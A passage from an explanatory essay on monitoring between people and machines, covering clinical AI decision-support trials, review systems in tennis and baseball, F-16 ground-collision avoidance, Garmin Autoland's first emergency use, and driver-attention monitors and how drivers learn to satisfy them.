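Ignoring an alert can also be the right decision. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 records from 2024, when clinicians were using the earlier version. The physicians found actively harmful recommendations in 115 visits (7.8%), and 67 of these recommendations appeared in the final notes. Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of all visits, so they were willing to disregard the tool, but they didn't reliably disregard its harmful advice. But in 118 visits, clinicians fully removed a risk from their original notes after seeing the advice.

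These counts depend a lot on who judges the cases. Penda's own team reviewed 100 cases from the same version and found no unsafe advice. At a true rate of 7.8%, a random sample of 100 would contain about eight unsafe cases, so the two groups of reviewers probably applied different standards.

### What happened to the patients

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial of AI Consult, run between April and July 2025. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. Physicians who didn't know which group a patient was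 in decided which cases counted as treatment failure.

Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had AI Consult and 2.0% of the others, but the two groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI group and only 9% of the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, with a 95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The result is compatible with a useful benefit, no effect or slight harm.

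The notes did improve. When a panel of Kenyan family physicians rated a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher for both diagnoses and treatment plans if the clinician had the tool. The median visit took 11 minutes in both groups, whereas in the 2025 study visits took 16 minutes with the tool and 13 without it.

### Why better notes might not mean healthier patients

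Treatment failures were rare, and the researchers had designed the trial to detect only a halving of the rate, from 2% to 1%. If every treatment failure resulted from a treatment error, and AI Consult prevented 13% of those errors, as in the 2025 study, failures would fall from 2.0% to about 1.7%, far too small a change for this trial to detect. If rarity is the explanation, a much larger trial should find a benefit. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that such a trial would need about 139,000 people.

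Two weeks may also be too short to show a benefit, since untreated high blood pressure, for example, can take years to cause serious harm. But if AI Consult helped mainly by catching such conditions, clinicians who had it should have diagnosed more cases during the trial. They newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of eligible adults, compared with 5.5% for clinicians without the tool, a difference that was not statistically significant. This makes one of the more likely delayed benefits less likely, but it doesn't rule out delayed benefits from other improvements.

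Ignored alerts could also have weakened the effect. The panel examined 1,000 red alerts from the trial and judged 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in about 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel considered the clinicians' response justified in 28% of cases. If ignored alerts are the main problem, getting clinicians to follow more of the advice should reduce treatment failures. Researchers could test that by randomly assigning clinics to receive coaching. In the 2025 study, coaching came with fewer rated errors, but patients did not report feeling significantly better. When called eight days after their visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. About 60% of patients did not respond to that call, so the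 comparison is weak.

Many of the errors may have little effect on patients. In the 2025 study, physicians found treatment errors in about half of all visits, yet only around 4% of the patients reached by phone were not feeling better. Many common infections get better even with the wrong treatment. If this is the explanation, even a very large trial would show only a small benefit. A more direct test would check whether treatment fails more often after visits that reviewers rated badly.

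The notes may also have improved more than the care did. If so, people who only read the notes should see an improvement, while someone who examines the patient should see little. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) found roughly this pattern at two clinics in Nigeria. Health workers wrote a care plan, received comments from a language model and revised the plan. An on-site physician then examined and treated the same patient, and later judged both versions of the plan without being told which was which.

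The on-site physicians found at least one error in 64% of the original plans and 63% of the revised ones. Academic physicians also judged the plans for 59 selected patients from written records, and found errors in 63% of the originals and 48% of the revisions. The on-site physicians saw no significant improvement for those same patients. The model's comments led health workers to order 27 more anaemia tests, only one of which was positive. The comments also led them to drop 30 malaria tests that would have been negative and one that would have been positive.

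The academic physicians might still have been right. They had more training, and much of the disagreement seems to have been about how much patients would gain from treatment for high blood pressure. The health workers' opinion is less useful. They reported that the model helped them give better care in 95% of visits, but they were only slightly better than chance at choosing which of its recommendations to follow.

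Rarity and errors that don't matter are probably the best explanations for the Kenyan result. Both fit the numbers even if the tool is of some use, and both imply that any benefit to the average patient is small. The Nigerian study is a good reason to be cautious about even the improvement in rated errors, because the Kenyan reviewers also worked from notes.

### Looking for bias across many decisions

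AI Consult checks each visit separately, but systematic bias usually shows up only over a series of decisions. Anchoring, for example, means judging something relative to an earlier reference point. A reviewer's own recent decisions can act as that reference point, so the same application can get a different verdict depending on what the reviewer decided before it.

Echterhoff, Yarmand and McAuley (2022), in *AI-Moderated Decision-Making*, examined 26,174 decisions by 117 reviewers of applications to a US graduate programme. They trained a classifier to predict the admissions committee's final decision from 305 features of each application, such as grades. The features did not include the order in which a reviewer had read the files, so that order could not influence the predictions. The longer a reviewer had gone without accepting anyone, the less their decisions matched the classifier's.

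Reviewers also became less likely to accept the next applicant as a run of rejections grew longer (correlation −0.25). This correlation alone is poor evidence of anchoring, because a strict reviewer, or one with many weak applications, would produce the same pattern without being influenced by earlier decisions. The comparison with the classifier is more convincing because it accounts for the quality of the applications.

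To correct past decisions, the researchers estimated the probability that a reviewer was anchored as 1 − *λe*^(−*λx*), where *x* is the number of decisions since the last acceptance and *λ* is a constant fitted to the data. The probability approaches one as the run of rejections gets longer. The program then randomly labelled the reviewer as anchored or not, using that probability. If the label was "anchored" and the classifier favoured the applicant, the program changed a rejection to an acceptance, but it never changed an acceptance to a rejection.

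This raised agreement with the committee by about 2%. The share of matching decisions rose from 90% to 97% among applicants the committee admitted and stayed at 84% among those it rejected. The correlation with earlier decisions barely changed, from −0.25 to −0.24, so most of the gain probably came from replacing some human decisions with those of a classifier that was very good at predicting the committee, not from removing anchoring.

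Echterhoff and colleagues also tried to prevent anchoring by changing the order of cases. They considered it unethical to experiment on real applicants, so they asked 90 online workers to read product reviews and say whether the products interested them. One neural network estimated how anchored a worker was, and another program used that estimate to choose the next review. Choosing reviews this way raised agreement with the original reviewers' star ratings by about 7% compared with a random order, and the better of two versions weakened the correlation from −0.22 to −0.15. Alternating strong and weak reviews raised agreement by 3%.

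This is better evidence that a machine can reduce anchoring, because the workers still made every decision themselves. But a star rating is a strange standard for whether somebody else is interested in a product, since a person can reasonably have no interest in a book that another reader loved. The method is also of limited use in an emergency, because a pilot can't choose the order in which problems occur.

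### When the machine shares the operator's bias

The admissions classifier learned from the committee's decisions, which relied partly on the reviewers' ratings, so its standard of correctness came partly from the people it was supposed to check. Echterhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the decisions depended on the ratings and say the effect is hard to estimate.

This matters more for prejudices that most reviewers share than for anchoring. Anchoring depends on which file a reviewer read before, so it affects different applicants in different directions and should partly cancel out in the training data. But if reviewers all undervalue applicants from little-known universities, the committee probably will too, and the classifier will learn the same bias. It will then raise no alert for biased rejections, which will make them look sound. It could even flag a fair reviewer for departing from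 the usual pattern.

A standard from outside the group, such as a biopsy result or a clinical guideline, helps in checking a decision. AI Consult uses guidelines, but its only information about the patient is what the clinician writes. It can flag a missing vital sign, because vital signs should be recorded for every patient. It is much less likely to flag a symptom that the clinician never asked about. Of the 12 safety reports during the 2025 study, three involved visits where the tool could not have helped, because the clinician had not recorded the necessary details or the patient had left early.

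To test how much incomplete notes matter, Abaluck and colleagues gave the language model the same health workers' plans again, but with the on-site physicians' descriptions of the patients instead of the workers'. The model's advice about laboratory tests improved. Recommendations that would bring the plan closer to the physician's rose from 0.37 to 0.47 per patient, and those that would move it further away fell from 0.49 to 0.42. The model's advice about prescriptions hardly changed. Incomplete notes therefore explain some of the bad advice but not most of it. A cockpit AI has an advantage because it can read the aircraft's instruments directly instead of relying on the pilot's description.

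## How people decide once a machine reviews them

People who expect a machine to check them may decide differently, so a monitor can change even the decisions it never corrects. Sport offers unusually good data on this because umpires make split-second calls, cameras record where the ball went, and review began on a known date.

Professional tennis introduced Hawk-Eye review in March 2006. Hawk-Eye combines pictures from several cameras to reconstruct the ball's path, with an average error of 3.6 mm. When a player challenges an umpire's call, Hawk-Eye's result appears on a large screen in front of the crowd and overrides the umpire. A player has two or three challenges per set and loses one only if the umpire was right.

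*AI Oversight and Human Mistakes* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compared 109 men's singles tennis matches without Hawk-Eye review with 589 matches with it, all played between 2005 and 2008. Hawk-Eye was already recording ball positions at the tournaments without review, so the researchers knew the correct call in both periods. The match data contained only the corrected calls, so they used records of challenges to work out what the umpires had originally called. They focused on 16,812 bounces within 100 mm of a line. Before review was introduced, umpires got 13.9% of such bounces wrong, and 33% of those within 20 mm.

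### More of one error and less of the other

Without review, umpires called "in" on 42.8% of balls that landed within 20 mm of the line. With review, they did so on 49.0%, although the share that landed in hardly changed. They therefore missed more balls that were out, but stopped play less often for balls that were in.

| Where the ball landed | Change in wrong calls (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
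|---|---|---|
| Out, by up to 20 mm | +8.6 | −0.1 to +16.3 |
| In, by up to 20 mm | −4.1 | −11.4 to +4.0 |
| In, by 20–40 mm | −7.7 | −13.6 to −1.3 |

The intervals are wide because the data cover only 35 tournaments. The contrast between the two sides of the line is more reliable than any single row. The change for balls just out was 14.5 points higher than the average change for the two groups of balls that were in (interval 1.7 to 25.9). But nobody assigned review to tournaments at random. When the researchers compared only events observed both with and without review, the contrast shrank to 10.2 points and was no longer statistically significant.

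It is doubtful that review made umpires more accurate overall. Within 100 mm of the line, the error rate fell by 1.4 percentage points. After adjusting for differences between the calls and matches, the fall was 1.1 points and not statistically significant. The error rate fell by 2.3 points on shots during rallies but did not change on serves. Umpires may have become slightly worse on the closest calls, those within 20 mm of the line. About half of these balls were out, so the first two rows of the table together imply roughly two more errors per hundred calls, though that estimate is very uncertain.

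### The cost of being overruled

Under the rules of tennis, a wrong "out" call is more awkward to correct than a wrong "in" call. If a player successfully challenges a wrong "in" call, the point ends and the right player wins it. But a wrong "out" call has already stopped play, so the umpire must judge whether the opponent could have returned the ball, and either award the point or have it replayed, which often infuriates one of the players.

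An umpire who dislikes such scenes has a reason to call doubtful balls in. Suppose the umpire believes the ball was in with probability *p*. Let *a* be the umpire's loss from wrongly calling a ball in, and *b* the loss from wrongly calling one out. The expected loss is (1 − *p*)*a* for calling the ball in and *pb* for calling it out, so the umpire does best to call it in whenever *p* is above *a* / (*a* + *b*).

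If both errors carry a penalty of 1, the umpire does best to call a ball in when the chance that it is in exceeds 50%, and this threshold also gives the fewest errors. Suppose that public review raises the penalty for a wrong "out" call to 1.5. The threshold then drops to 40%. If 100 balls each have a 45% chance of being in, calling them all out produces 45 errors on average, with a total penalty of 67.5. Calling them all in produces ten more errors but lowers the total penalty to 55, so the umpire is better off doing that.

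Earlier versions of the paper used a fuller model, in which umpires also chose how attentive to be. Fear of being overruled could make them concentrate harder, while knowing that Hawk-Eye would fix their mistakes could make them relax. Almog and colleagues estimated from this model that review increased the weight umpires gave to avoiding a wrong "out" call by 37%, which would put the threshold at about 42% if the weight they gave to avoiding a wrong "in" call stayed the same. The current version omits the model and presents aversion to being overruled as one of several possible explanations.

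That is a sensible retreat, because umpires may just have been learning. Before review was introduced, 51.6% of the balls within 20 mm of the line were in, but umpires called only 42.8% in. The paper cites earlier research that also found professional officials calling balls out too often, and linked this to an illusion that makes moving objects appear further along their path than they are. Public corrections could have taught umpires to allow for the illusion.

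Umpires' behaviour within matches fits both explanations. After Hawk-Eye overturned an "out" call, umpires shifted towards calling balls in, by 11.5 points more than after an unsuccessful challenge to an "out" call. After it overturned an "in" call, they shifted towards calling balls out by 6.7 points, though this result was not quite statistically significant. Learning would produce adjustments in both directions. The cost explanation suggests a larger response to overturned "out" calls, for which the evidence is mixed.

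### Baseball umpires under review

Major League Baseball introduced a similar system in 2026. When a batter doesn't swing at a pitch, the umpire calls it a strike if it crossed the strike zone, an area above home plate, and a ball if it missed. Strikes help the pitcher and balls help the batter. The batter, pitcher or catcher can now challenge the call, and a camera-based system decides. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when a challenge fails. *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (Blum, 2026) reports that the system overturned 54% of challenged calls in its first season, and that catchers' challenges succeeded far more often than batters'.

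Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, analysed 4.1 million calls from 2015 to August 2026. They wanted to know whether umpires had moved their boundary between balls and strikes or had become better at telling the two apart. At each edge of the zone, they fitted a curve for the probability of a strike call:

P(strike) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*d* + *α*)/*σ*))

Here *d* is how many inches inside the edge the pitch passed. The umpire is equally likely to call a ball or a strike at *d* = −*α*, so *α* measures how far outside the edge the umpire's boundary lies. The parameter *σ* measures how gradually the calls change from balls to strikes. A smaller *σ* means the umpire distinguishes more sharply between pitches on either side of the boundary.

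In 2026 every edge of the boundary except the top moved inwards by more than the trend since 2015 predicted. The boundary's sharpness stayed close to its trend. Umpires had mostly changed where they placed the boundary, which also seems to have happened in tennis.

The errors also changed mainly on one side. The table shows the share of pitches close to an edge that were called wrongly, for three of the study's six types of pitch.

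| Type of pitch | Outside the zone but called a strike, 2015–25 → 2026 | Inside the zone but called a ball, 2015–25 → 2026 | All wrong calls, 2015–25 → 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-seam fastball | 41.9% → 25.0% | 15.3% → 15.4% | 27.1% → 19.9% |
| Curveball | 43.5% → 29.2% | 14.3% → 15.5% | 26.1% → 21.9% |
| Changeup | 40.8% → 20.2% | 13.3% → 18.1% | 26.9% → 19.2% |

On changeups, umpires made fewer errors overall but significantly more that hurt pitchers, so pitchers have some grounds for complaint.

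These figures probably overstate how much review improved the umpires, because the league also redefined the strike zone in 2026. The researchers judged every season's calls against the new zone, so some earlier "errors" followed the standards of the time. Their model of the boundary adjusts for the change in definition, but all umpires got the new zone and the new review in the same year, so the two effects are hard to separate.

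Other evidence suggests that the new definition is only part of the explanation. FanGraphs' *The Strike Zone Is Shrinking* estimated that for a six-foot batter, the zone umpires actually called shrank from about 454 to 439 square inches. The league had expected a smaller reduction, from 449 to 443, though its figures applied only to one count of balls and strikes. But FanGraphs' *Strike Zone Update Part 2* found that calls were already shifting in batters' favour before challenges began. If that shift had recently accelerated, a straight-line forecast from 2015 would miss some of it and attribute too much of the change to review. NBC Sports' *Players say MLB's robot umpires are shrinking the strike zone* reported that players had noticed the smaller zone and that walks, which batters earn after four balls, had risen sharply in the season's first month, but it found no direct evidence that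 review was the cause.

The explanation that umpires avoid the more embarrassing kind of error is weaker in baseball than in tennis. Correcting a baseball call usually just changes the count of balls and strikes, whichever way the umpire erred, so baseball has no obvious equivalent of the stopped point in tennis. Umpires had been calling too many strikes by the new standard, and they moved towards it. This looks more like learning which calls would be overturned than avoiding embarrassment.

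However, umpires don't seem to have learned much that lasted from individual corrections. After the system changed a ball to a strike, umpires called a slightly larger zone at that edge for the rest of the game. Lee and colleagues could no longer detect the adjustment by the start of the umpires' next game, although they could not rule out a small lasting effect. In tennis, by contrast, the shift seemed to grow over more than a year. Baseball umpires may have moved their boundary more because they knew the new zone and expected review than because particular calls were overturned.

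Review also changed some biases more than others. Before 2026, umpires tended to call a smaller strike zone for star batters than for others, but this difference has since narrowed. They still called the largest zone when the batter had three balls and no strikes, and the smallest when he had two strikes and no balls.

Players left many errors uncorrected. When a call was wrong by one to three inches and their team had a challenge left, batters challenged it roughly 19–30% of the time, and pitchers and catchers 31–65%. Their choices followed what they could see from the field much more closely than the pitch's exact position.

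### Clinicians, pilots and commanders

The mechanism in the tennis model requires only a person who minds being corrected and a review process that makes one error more unpleasant than the other. Many workplaces have both. If a hospital's software interrupts doctors who omit a test but never those who order an unnecessary one, doctors could avoid interruptions by ordering more tests. A cockpit system that warns pilots when they continue into bad weather, but not when they turn back too early, would similarly encourage them to turn back.

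Such a shift can be desirable. Missing a cancer is usually worse than recalling a healthy woman for another test, so a radiologist should not treat the two errors as equal. In tennis, Almog and colleagues saw no reason to think that one kind of wrong call was worse than the other before review was introduced. The shift becomes a problem when the review process adds a penalty unrelated to the consequences of the decision.

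The size of the effect in sport is a poor guide to other work. Umpires make quick perceptual judgments in front of a crowd, whereas a clinician may get a private alert and have time to think. Hawk-Eye is nearly perfect, but workers reviewed by a less reliable machine can reasonably dispute its verdict, so being overruled may embarrass them less. The researchers also warn that in other jobs the people who most dislike correction may leave, so a study of those who stay could understate the effect.

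A bigger difference is that most decisions outside sport can't be checked quickly and with certainty. A doctor may not learn for months whether a diagnosis was right. A commander who calls off an attack may never find out whether the target was genuine, while an attack that hits civilians may become widely known. If review makes commanders more cautious, fewer attacks will hit civilians, but commanders may call off more attacks on genuine targets. That could still be the right choice, but the records wouldn't show how many genuine targets were missed.

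When the correct answer isn't known, a machine reviewer can only reward people for agreeing with it. Umpires who learn to anticipate Hawk-Eye learn where the ball landed, but clinicians who learn to anticipate a tool such as AI Consult may learn its mistakes as well as its correct advice. This could happen even to someone who decides before seeing any recommendation, so asking for the human's answer first, a common defence against automation bias, might not prevent it. The operator and the machine would then make mistakes on the same cases more often, making the operator a weaker check on the machine.

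### Counting the errors that review causes

The number of corrections a monitor makes is a poor measure of its value. Suppose an operator makes 10 errors in 100 decisions when working alone, but 13 with a monitor because they relax or become too cautious. If the monitor catches 20% of those errors, it makes 2.6 corrections, but 10.4 errors remain, more than the operator made alone. In general, if the operator makes *e*₀ errors alone and *e*₁ under review, and the monitor catches a share *k* and adds *f* errors of its own, the monitor reduces total errors only if *e*₁(1 − *k*) + *f* is less than *e*₀.

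Tennis passes this test easily. Within 100 mm of the line, umpires made 13.9 errors per 100 calls without review and about 12.5 with it. Players challenged roughly 43% of the wrong calls, which left about 7 errors per 100 calls. This slightly overstates the improvement, because a successful challenge to a wrong "out" call sometimes led only to a replay. Review had the side effect of shifting umpires towards calling balls in, but it still made the final decisions much more accurate. If a monitor caught fewer errors or made more of its own, side effects could more easily outweigh its benefits.

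To measure those effects, developers need to know how people decided before the monitor could influence them. They can run it silently at first, as Hawk-Eye ran before players could challenge calls. Once it is active, they should record each person's original decision as well as the corrected one, and count errors in each direction separately. They can also change what triggers a correction. If a cockpit system questions an unnecessary diversion as readily as a risky approach, pilots have less reason to favour either one to avoid an alert.

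## From warning the operator to taking control

Designers also have to decide what a machine should do when its checks suggest that an operator is failing. It could simplify the display, warn the operator, ask them to confirm an action, delay the action, call another person or take over. Each of these responses usually takes more control from the operator than the one before. The harm caused by a false alarm or a missed problem also differs from one response to the next.

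| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of missing a real problem |
|---|---|---|
| Simplify the display | The operator briefly loses sight of something useful | The operator stays overloaded but can still act |
| Warn | An interruption, and less attention to later warnings | The operator carries on unaware |
| Ask for confirmation | A few seconds, and a habit of confirming without thinking | A mistaken action takes effect at once |
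| Delay the action | Serious harm if the action was right and urgent | An irreversible mistake goes through |
| Call another person | That person's time, which someone else may need | Nobody else learns that the operator needs help |
| Take over | The machine replaces a sound decision and may cause an accident | An incapacitated operator crashes |

The order is only rough, because delaying an action can be more dangerous than anything else on the list, even though it seems mild. A five-second hold before an engine shuts down would help a pilot who had picked the wrong engine, but if the engine were on fire, it would let the fire burn for five more seconds. The machine's misses also do more harm once people rely on it, because an operator who expects a warning may stop checking for the problem.

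How strongly a machine should intervene depends on how often its alarms are right. If an alarm is right with probability *p*, and the response does good *B* when the operator needs it and harm *H* when they don't, the response is worthwhile on average only if *pB* > (1 − *p*)*H*. The hypothetical stress detector's alarms were right about 11% of the time, so a response to them would have to do at least eight times as much good when needed as harm when not. Hiding irrelevant aircraft from a radar screen might meet that standard, but taking the controls from a pilot almost certainly would not.

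### A fighter jet that pulls itself up

The US Air Force nevertheless lets software take the controls of its F-16 fighters. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes a student pilot who lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g (eight times the force of gravity). His jet fell from a height of over three miles to under 4,400 feet in seconds while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. Less than four seconds before it would have hit the ground, the jet rolled upright, climbed at 5 g and levelled off. The instructor didn't know whether the student or the software had saved it until he watched the recording.

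The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, is software that predicts the aircraft's path from its satellite position and altitude and compares it with a digital terrain map stored on board. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system prompts the pilot to pull up. If the pilot does nothing, it rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g and returns control to the pilot. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the system starts this manoeuvre at the last instant, and the pilot can override it.

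Auto GCAS doesn't need to estimate the pilot's mental state, because a jet about to hit a mountain has to climb whether its pilot is unconscious, distracted or absorbed in chasing a target. In June 2020, Auto GCAS saved an F-22 over Alaska whose pilot was disoriented but not reported to have passed out. A stress classifier would have to recognise disorientation and unconsciousness from different bodily signs.

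Waiting until the last moment should keep false alarms rare. Fighter pilots often dive at the ground on purpose, and nearly all of them pull up well before they have to. Suppose that in one of 10,000 steep dives the pilot has passed out. A system that acted ten seconds before the last safe moment might interrupt all 10,000. If only four of the conscious pilots had not pulled up by that moment, a system that waited until then would act five times, and one of those takeovers would save a life. The share of correct takeovers would rise from 0.01% to 20%, with no better information about the pilot. These numbers are invented, but any system that can safely wait gains in the same way.

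The software can wait longer than a warning could. If a jet dives at an angle *γ* and a constant speed *v*, and pulls up with level wings at *n* times the force of gravity, the height it loses is

(*v*² / *g*) × ln[(*n* − cos *γ*) / (*n* − 1)]

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At 250 metres per second, 45 degrees and 5 g, that is about 450 metres. A pilot who needed two seconds to react to a warning would fall another 350 metres first. A useful warning would therefore have to come at 800 metres or higher, where many more of the dives are deliberate. So although takeover is at the top of the ladder, it can produce fewer false alarms than a warning.

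Waiting leaves little margin for error, so the recovery may come too late if the map is wrong or the jet responds more slowly than predicted. The designers openly accepted some of this risk. They gave the system three requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last, so if the goals conflict, the system should let the pilot fly. This makes sense for an aircraft whose missions include flying low and in close formation, since pilots would probably switch off a system that kept interrupting them.

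The evidence that the recoveries work is good. Shapiro reports 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 test flights without a failure. He also counted four saves in service by 2016, when the Air Force expected the system to save ten lives over the F-16's remaining service life. The system seems to have passed that number already, though published totals differ. Lockheed Martin's undated page lists 12 F-16s and 13 pilots saved, and the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, also undated, lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’*, which was online in June 2026, gives the highest count, with 12 F-16s and three F-22s. The US Navy now plans to install the system on two of its own jets, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*.

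These are all counts of saves, so they can't show how often the system needlessly interrupts a pilot who was about to pull up. The argument that it rarely does so is based mainly on its design. A needless recovery should do limited harm, because it lasts only seconds and leaves the jet higher than before.

### An automatic landing with two conscious pilots

Landing an aircraft whose pilot has passed out takes much longer than recovering from a dive, which takes seconds. The aircraft electronics maker Garmin built Autoland for such emergencies. The Air Current traces the system to a 1999 crash in which a Learjet lost cabin pressure and flew on for hours with nobody responding on the radio. Everyone on board died, including the golfer Payne Stewart. When Autoland takes over, it picks an airport based on runway size, wind and weather, then flies there, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines.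 A pilot or passenger can start it with one button, or it can start automatically.

Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers was climbing out of Aspen, Colorado, when it suddenly lost cabin pressure at about 23,000 feet. The pilots put on oxygen masks. Garmin's software detected the low pressure and began an emergency descent. AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)* explains that Autoland then starts unless the pilots intervene. It started and selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver, the pilots' original destination.

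King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* quotes an automated radio call that announced "pilot incapacitation" and a landing in 19 minutes, but both pilots were conscious. According to the aircraft's operator, Buffalo River Aviation, they left Autoland engaged because they were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains and didn't know why the cabin had lost pressure. The company says they monitored the system and were ready to take back control. The aircraft landed safely.

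Whether this was a false alarm depends on whether the alarm was meant to detect a loss of pressure or an incapacitated crew. The loss of pressure was real, and it can knock a crew out. But the software could not detect that the pilots had put on their masks in time, and its radio message about them was wrong. Because of that message, the controller closed the airport to other traffic and the fire department turned out for two men who needed no treatment. The crew still judged the takeover acceptable, which shows that operators can want a machine to take control even when it is wrong about their condition.

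Autoland's reliability is a better reason to worry. The Air Current reports that regulators let Garmin meet lower standards than those for automatic landing systems on airliners, on the assumption that the crew was incapacitated. Suppose, for illustration, that Autoland lands safely 99% of the time. For passengers with an unconscious pilot, that is a huge improvement on almost certain death. But if a healthy crew would land safely 99.9% of the time, leaving Autoland on would make a crash ten times as likely. This crew was in icing over the Rockies with an unexplained failure, so their own odds were presumably worse than usual, and they could have stepped in if Autoland had gone wrong. Their decision to leave it on may have been right, but the approval process had not tested that use, and the flight manual limits Autoland to emergencies that result from pilot incapacitation.

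The system also made the pilots' job as supervisors harder than it needed to be. A pilot flying nearby recorded one of them saying they could talk only on the emergency frequency. They would have had to cancel Autoland to change frequency. The system cannot abandon a bad approach and try again, a limitation the flight manual omits. Garmin had designed Autoland's controls for frightened passengers, whom it wanted to keep away from the flight controls and the autopilot disconnect button.

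A reader commenting on Ryan's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* questioned the crew's decision, arguing that the aircraft spent ten minutes at 18,000 feet crossing high mountains when lower ground to the west would have allowed a faster descent. The reader wondered whether fear had left the pilots unable to act, even though they had oxygen. This is one reader's reconstruction, and the pilots had not spoken publicly when The Air Current covered the flight. If they were unable to act, the "incapacitation" message was more accurate than the operator's statement.

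An official investigation could help settle this. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) said it was investigating, and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, said it was deciding whether the event qualified for an investigation. Neither appears to have published findings. *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports that this is still the only recorded activation in a real emergency, so nobody can estimate how often the system will take over from a crew who could have managed without it.

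### Cars and drivers who supervise each other

Many new cars can steer, accelerate and brake by themselves while the driver watches the road and stays ready to intervene. The driver and the automation check each other, so these cars are probably the most common example of mutual monitoring. The weak point is the driver's attention. As UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) acknowledges, the better such a system works, the more drivers trust it and the less they supervise it. The car monitors drivers largely to keep them supervising it.

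UNECE is the United Nations commission that sets vehicle standards for many countries. Its regulation requires the car to check whether the driver's hands are on the wheel and where the driver is looking. The gaze check usually uses a camera. Software finds the eyes in the image and estimates the direction of gaze, or uses head position when the eyes aren't visible. Looking at the instrument panel counts as looking away. Above 10 km/h, the regulation sets these limits for a driver who keeps looking away from the road.

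| Time since the driver looked away | What the car must do by then |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Ask the driver to look at the road |
| 8 seconds | Repeat the request more strongly, with sound or vibration |
| 13 seconds | Tell the driver to take control immediately |
| 18 seconds | Begin bringing the car to a safe stop |

At 130 km/h, a car covers 650 metres in 18 seconds. These are the latest permitted times, and a manufacturer can make the car act sooner or skip steps. If the driver's inattention causes more than one such stop, the assistance must stay off for the rest of the trip.

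Either party can veto some manoeuvres. If the car proposes a lane change, it must wait for the driver to confirm, and it must not start the change while it is warning the driver to pay attention. Even after the driver confirms, the car must not move into a lane that it detects is blocked. The driver can override the car by braking, accelerating or steering, and the force needed to override the steering must not exceed 50 newtons, roughly the weight of a five-kilogram bag. The assistance can't start unless the car can monitor the driver.

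The camera measures only where the driver looks. According to the regulation, current systems can't directly detect when a driver is looking at the road but thinking about something else. A driver can also count as attentive again after looking back at the road for a fifth of a second, although manufacturers must have some way to deal with repeated glances away.

European Union rules extend a simpler check to cars without this automation. Since 7 July 2026, every new car and van in the EU has had to include a system that warns distracted drivers, according to the European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026). Under the Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU)* (2023), the car must warn a driver who has looked down for 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more, or for six seconds between 20 and 50 km/h. In difficult conditions, the car can wait another 1.5 seconds. Drivers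 can turn the warning off, but it comes back on each time they start the car.

These limits favour avoiding false alarms over catching every lapse. Research that the European Commission reviewed suggests that glances of more than two seconds already raise the risk of a crash significantly. A glance counts as "down" only if it is roughly 30 degrees or more below eye level, so a driver reading a phone mounted against the windscreen might never trigger the minimum warning. The *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU)* (2023) says it covers only long visual distraction for now because drivers and seating positions vary widely and the technology is immature. The Commission plans to adopt requirements by July 2027 that reflect progress in detecting repeated short glances and mind-wandering.

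### Whether drivers pay attention or satisfy the monitor

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by insurers, has studied what drivers do once they know how a monitor works. In *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a 2020 Tesla for a month. The car checked attention by measuring turning force on the steering wheel, not with a camera. If it detected no force, it displayed a reminder, then escalated to alarms, and finally slowed to a stop and locked the driver out of the feature.

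The drivers covered about 12,000 miles with the automation on and triggered 3,858 warnings, roughly one every three miles. In about half of these cases, they had at least one hand on the wheel but weren't turning it enough for the sensor to detect it. Most warnings ended within about three seconds because the driver nudged the wheel. Only 72 escalated. Of these, 16 ended in a lockout, and one driver accounted for 12 of those.

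From the first week to the fourth, drivers learned how long they could ignore the road before the car responded. Escalated warnings per 1,000 miles fell by 64%, but first reminders rose by 26%. Around the time of the alerts, drivers looked away, did other things and took both hands off the wheel more often than before. They also let go of the wheel sooner once an alert stopped. A manufacturer that looked only at escalated warnings might therefore wrongly conclude that drivers had become more attentive.

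Tennis umpires who learned to match Hawk-Eye's calls at least became better at judging where the ball landed. But a steering sensor measures only force on the wheel, which a driver can apply while looking at a phone.

In another experiment, IIHS lent 29 people a Volvo with similar automation for four weeks each. They ate, groomed themselves or used electronics more often with the automation on than when driving without it. One group, which drove after Volvo had updated the attention reminders, was distracted for more than 30% of the time it used the automation. IIHS had also changed how it recruited people, so the result is weak evidence of whether the update helped. An earlier IIHS study, *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, found that once people had used Volvo's system for a month, their chances of appearing disengaged had more than doubled.

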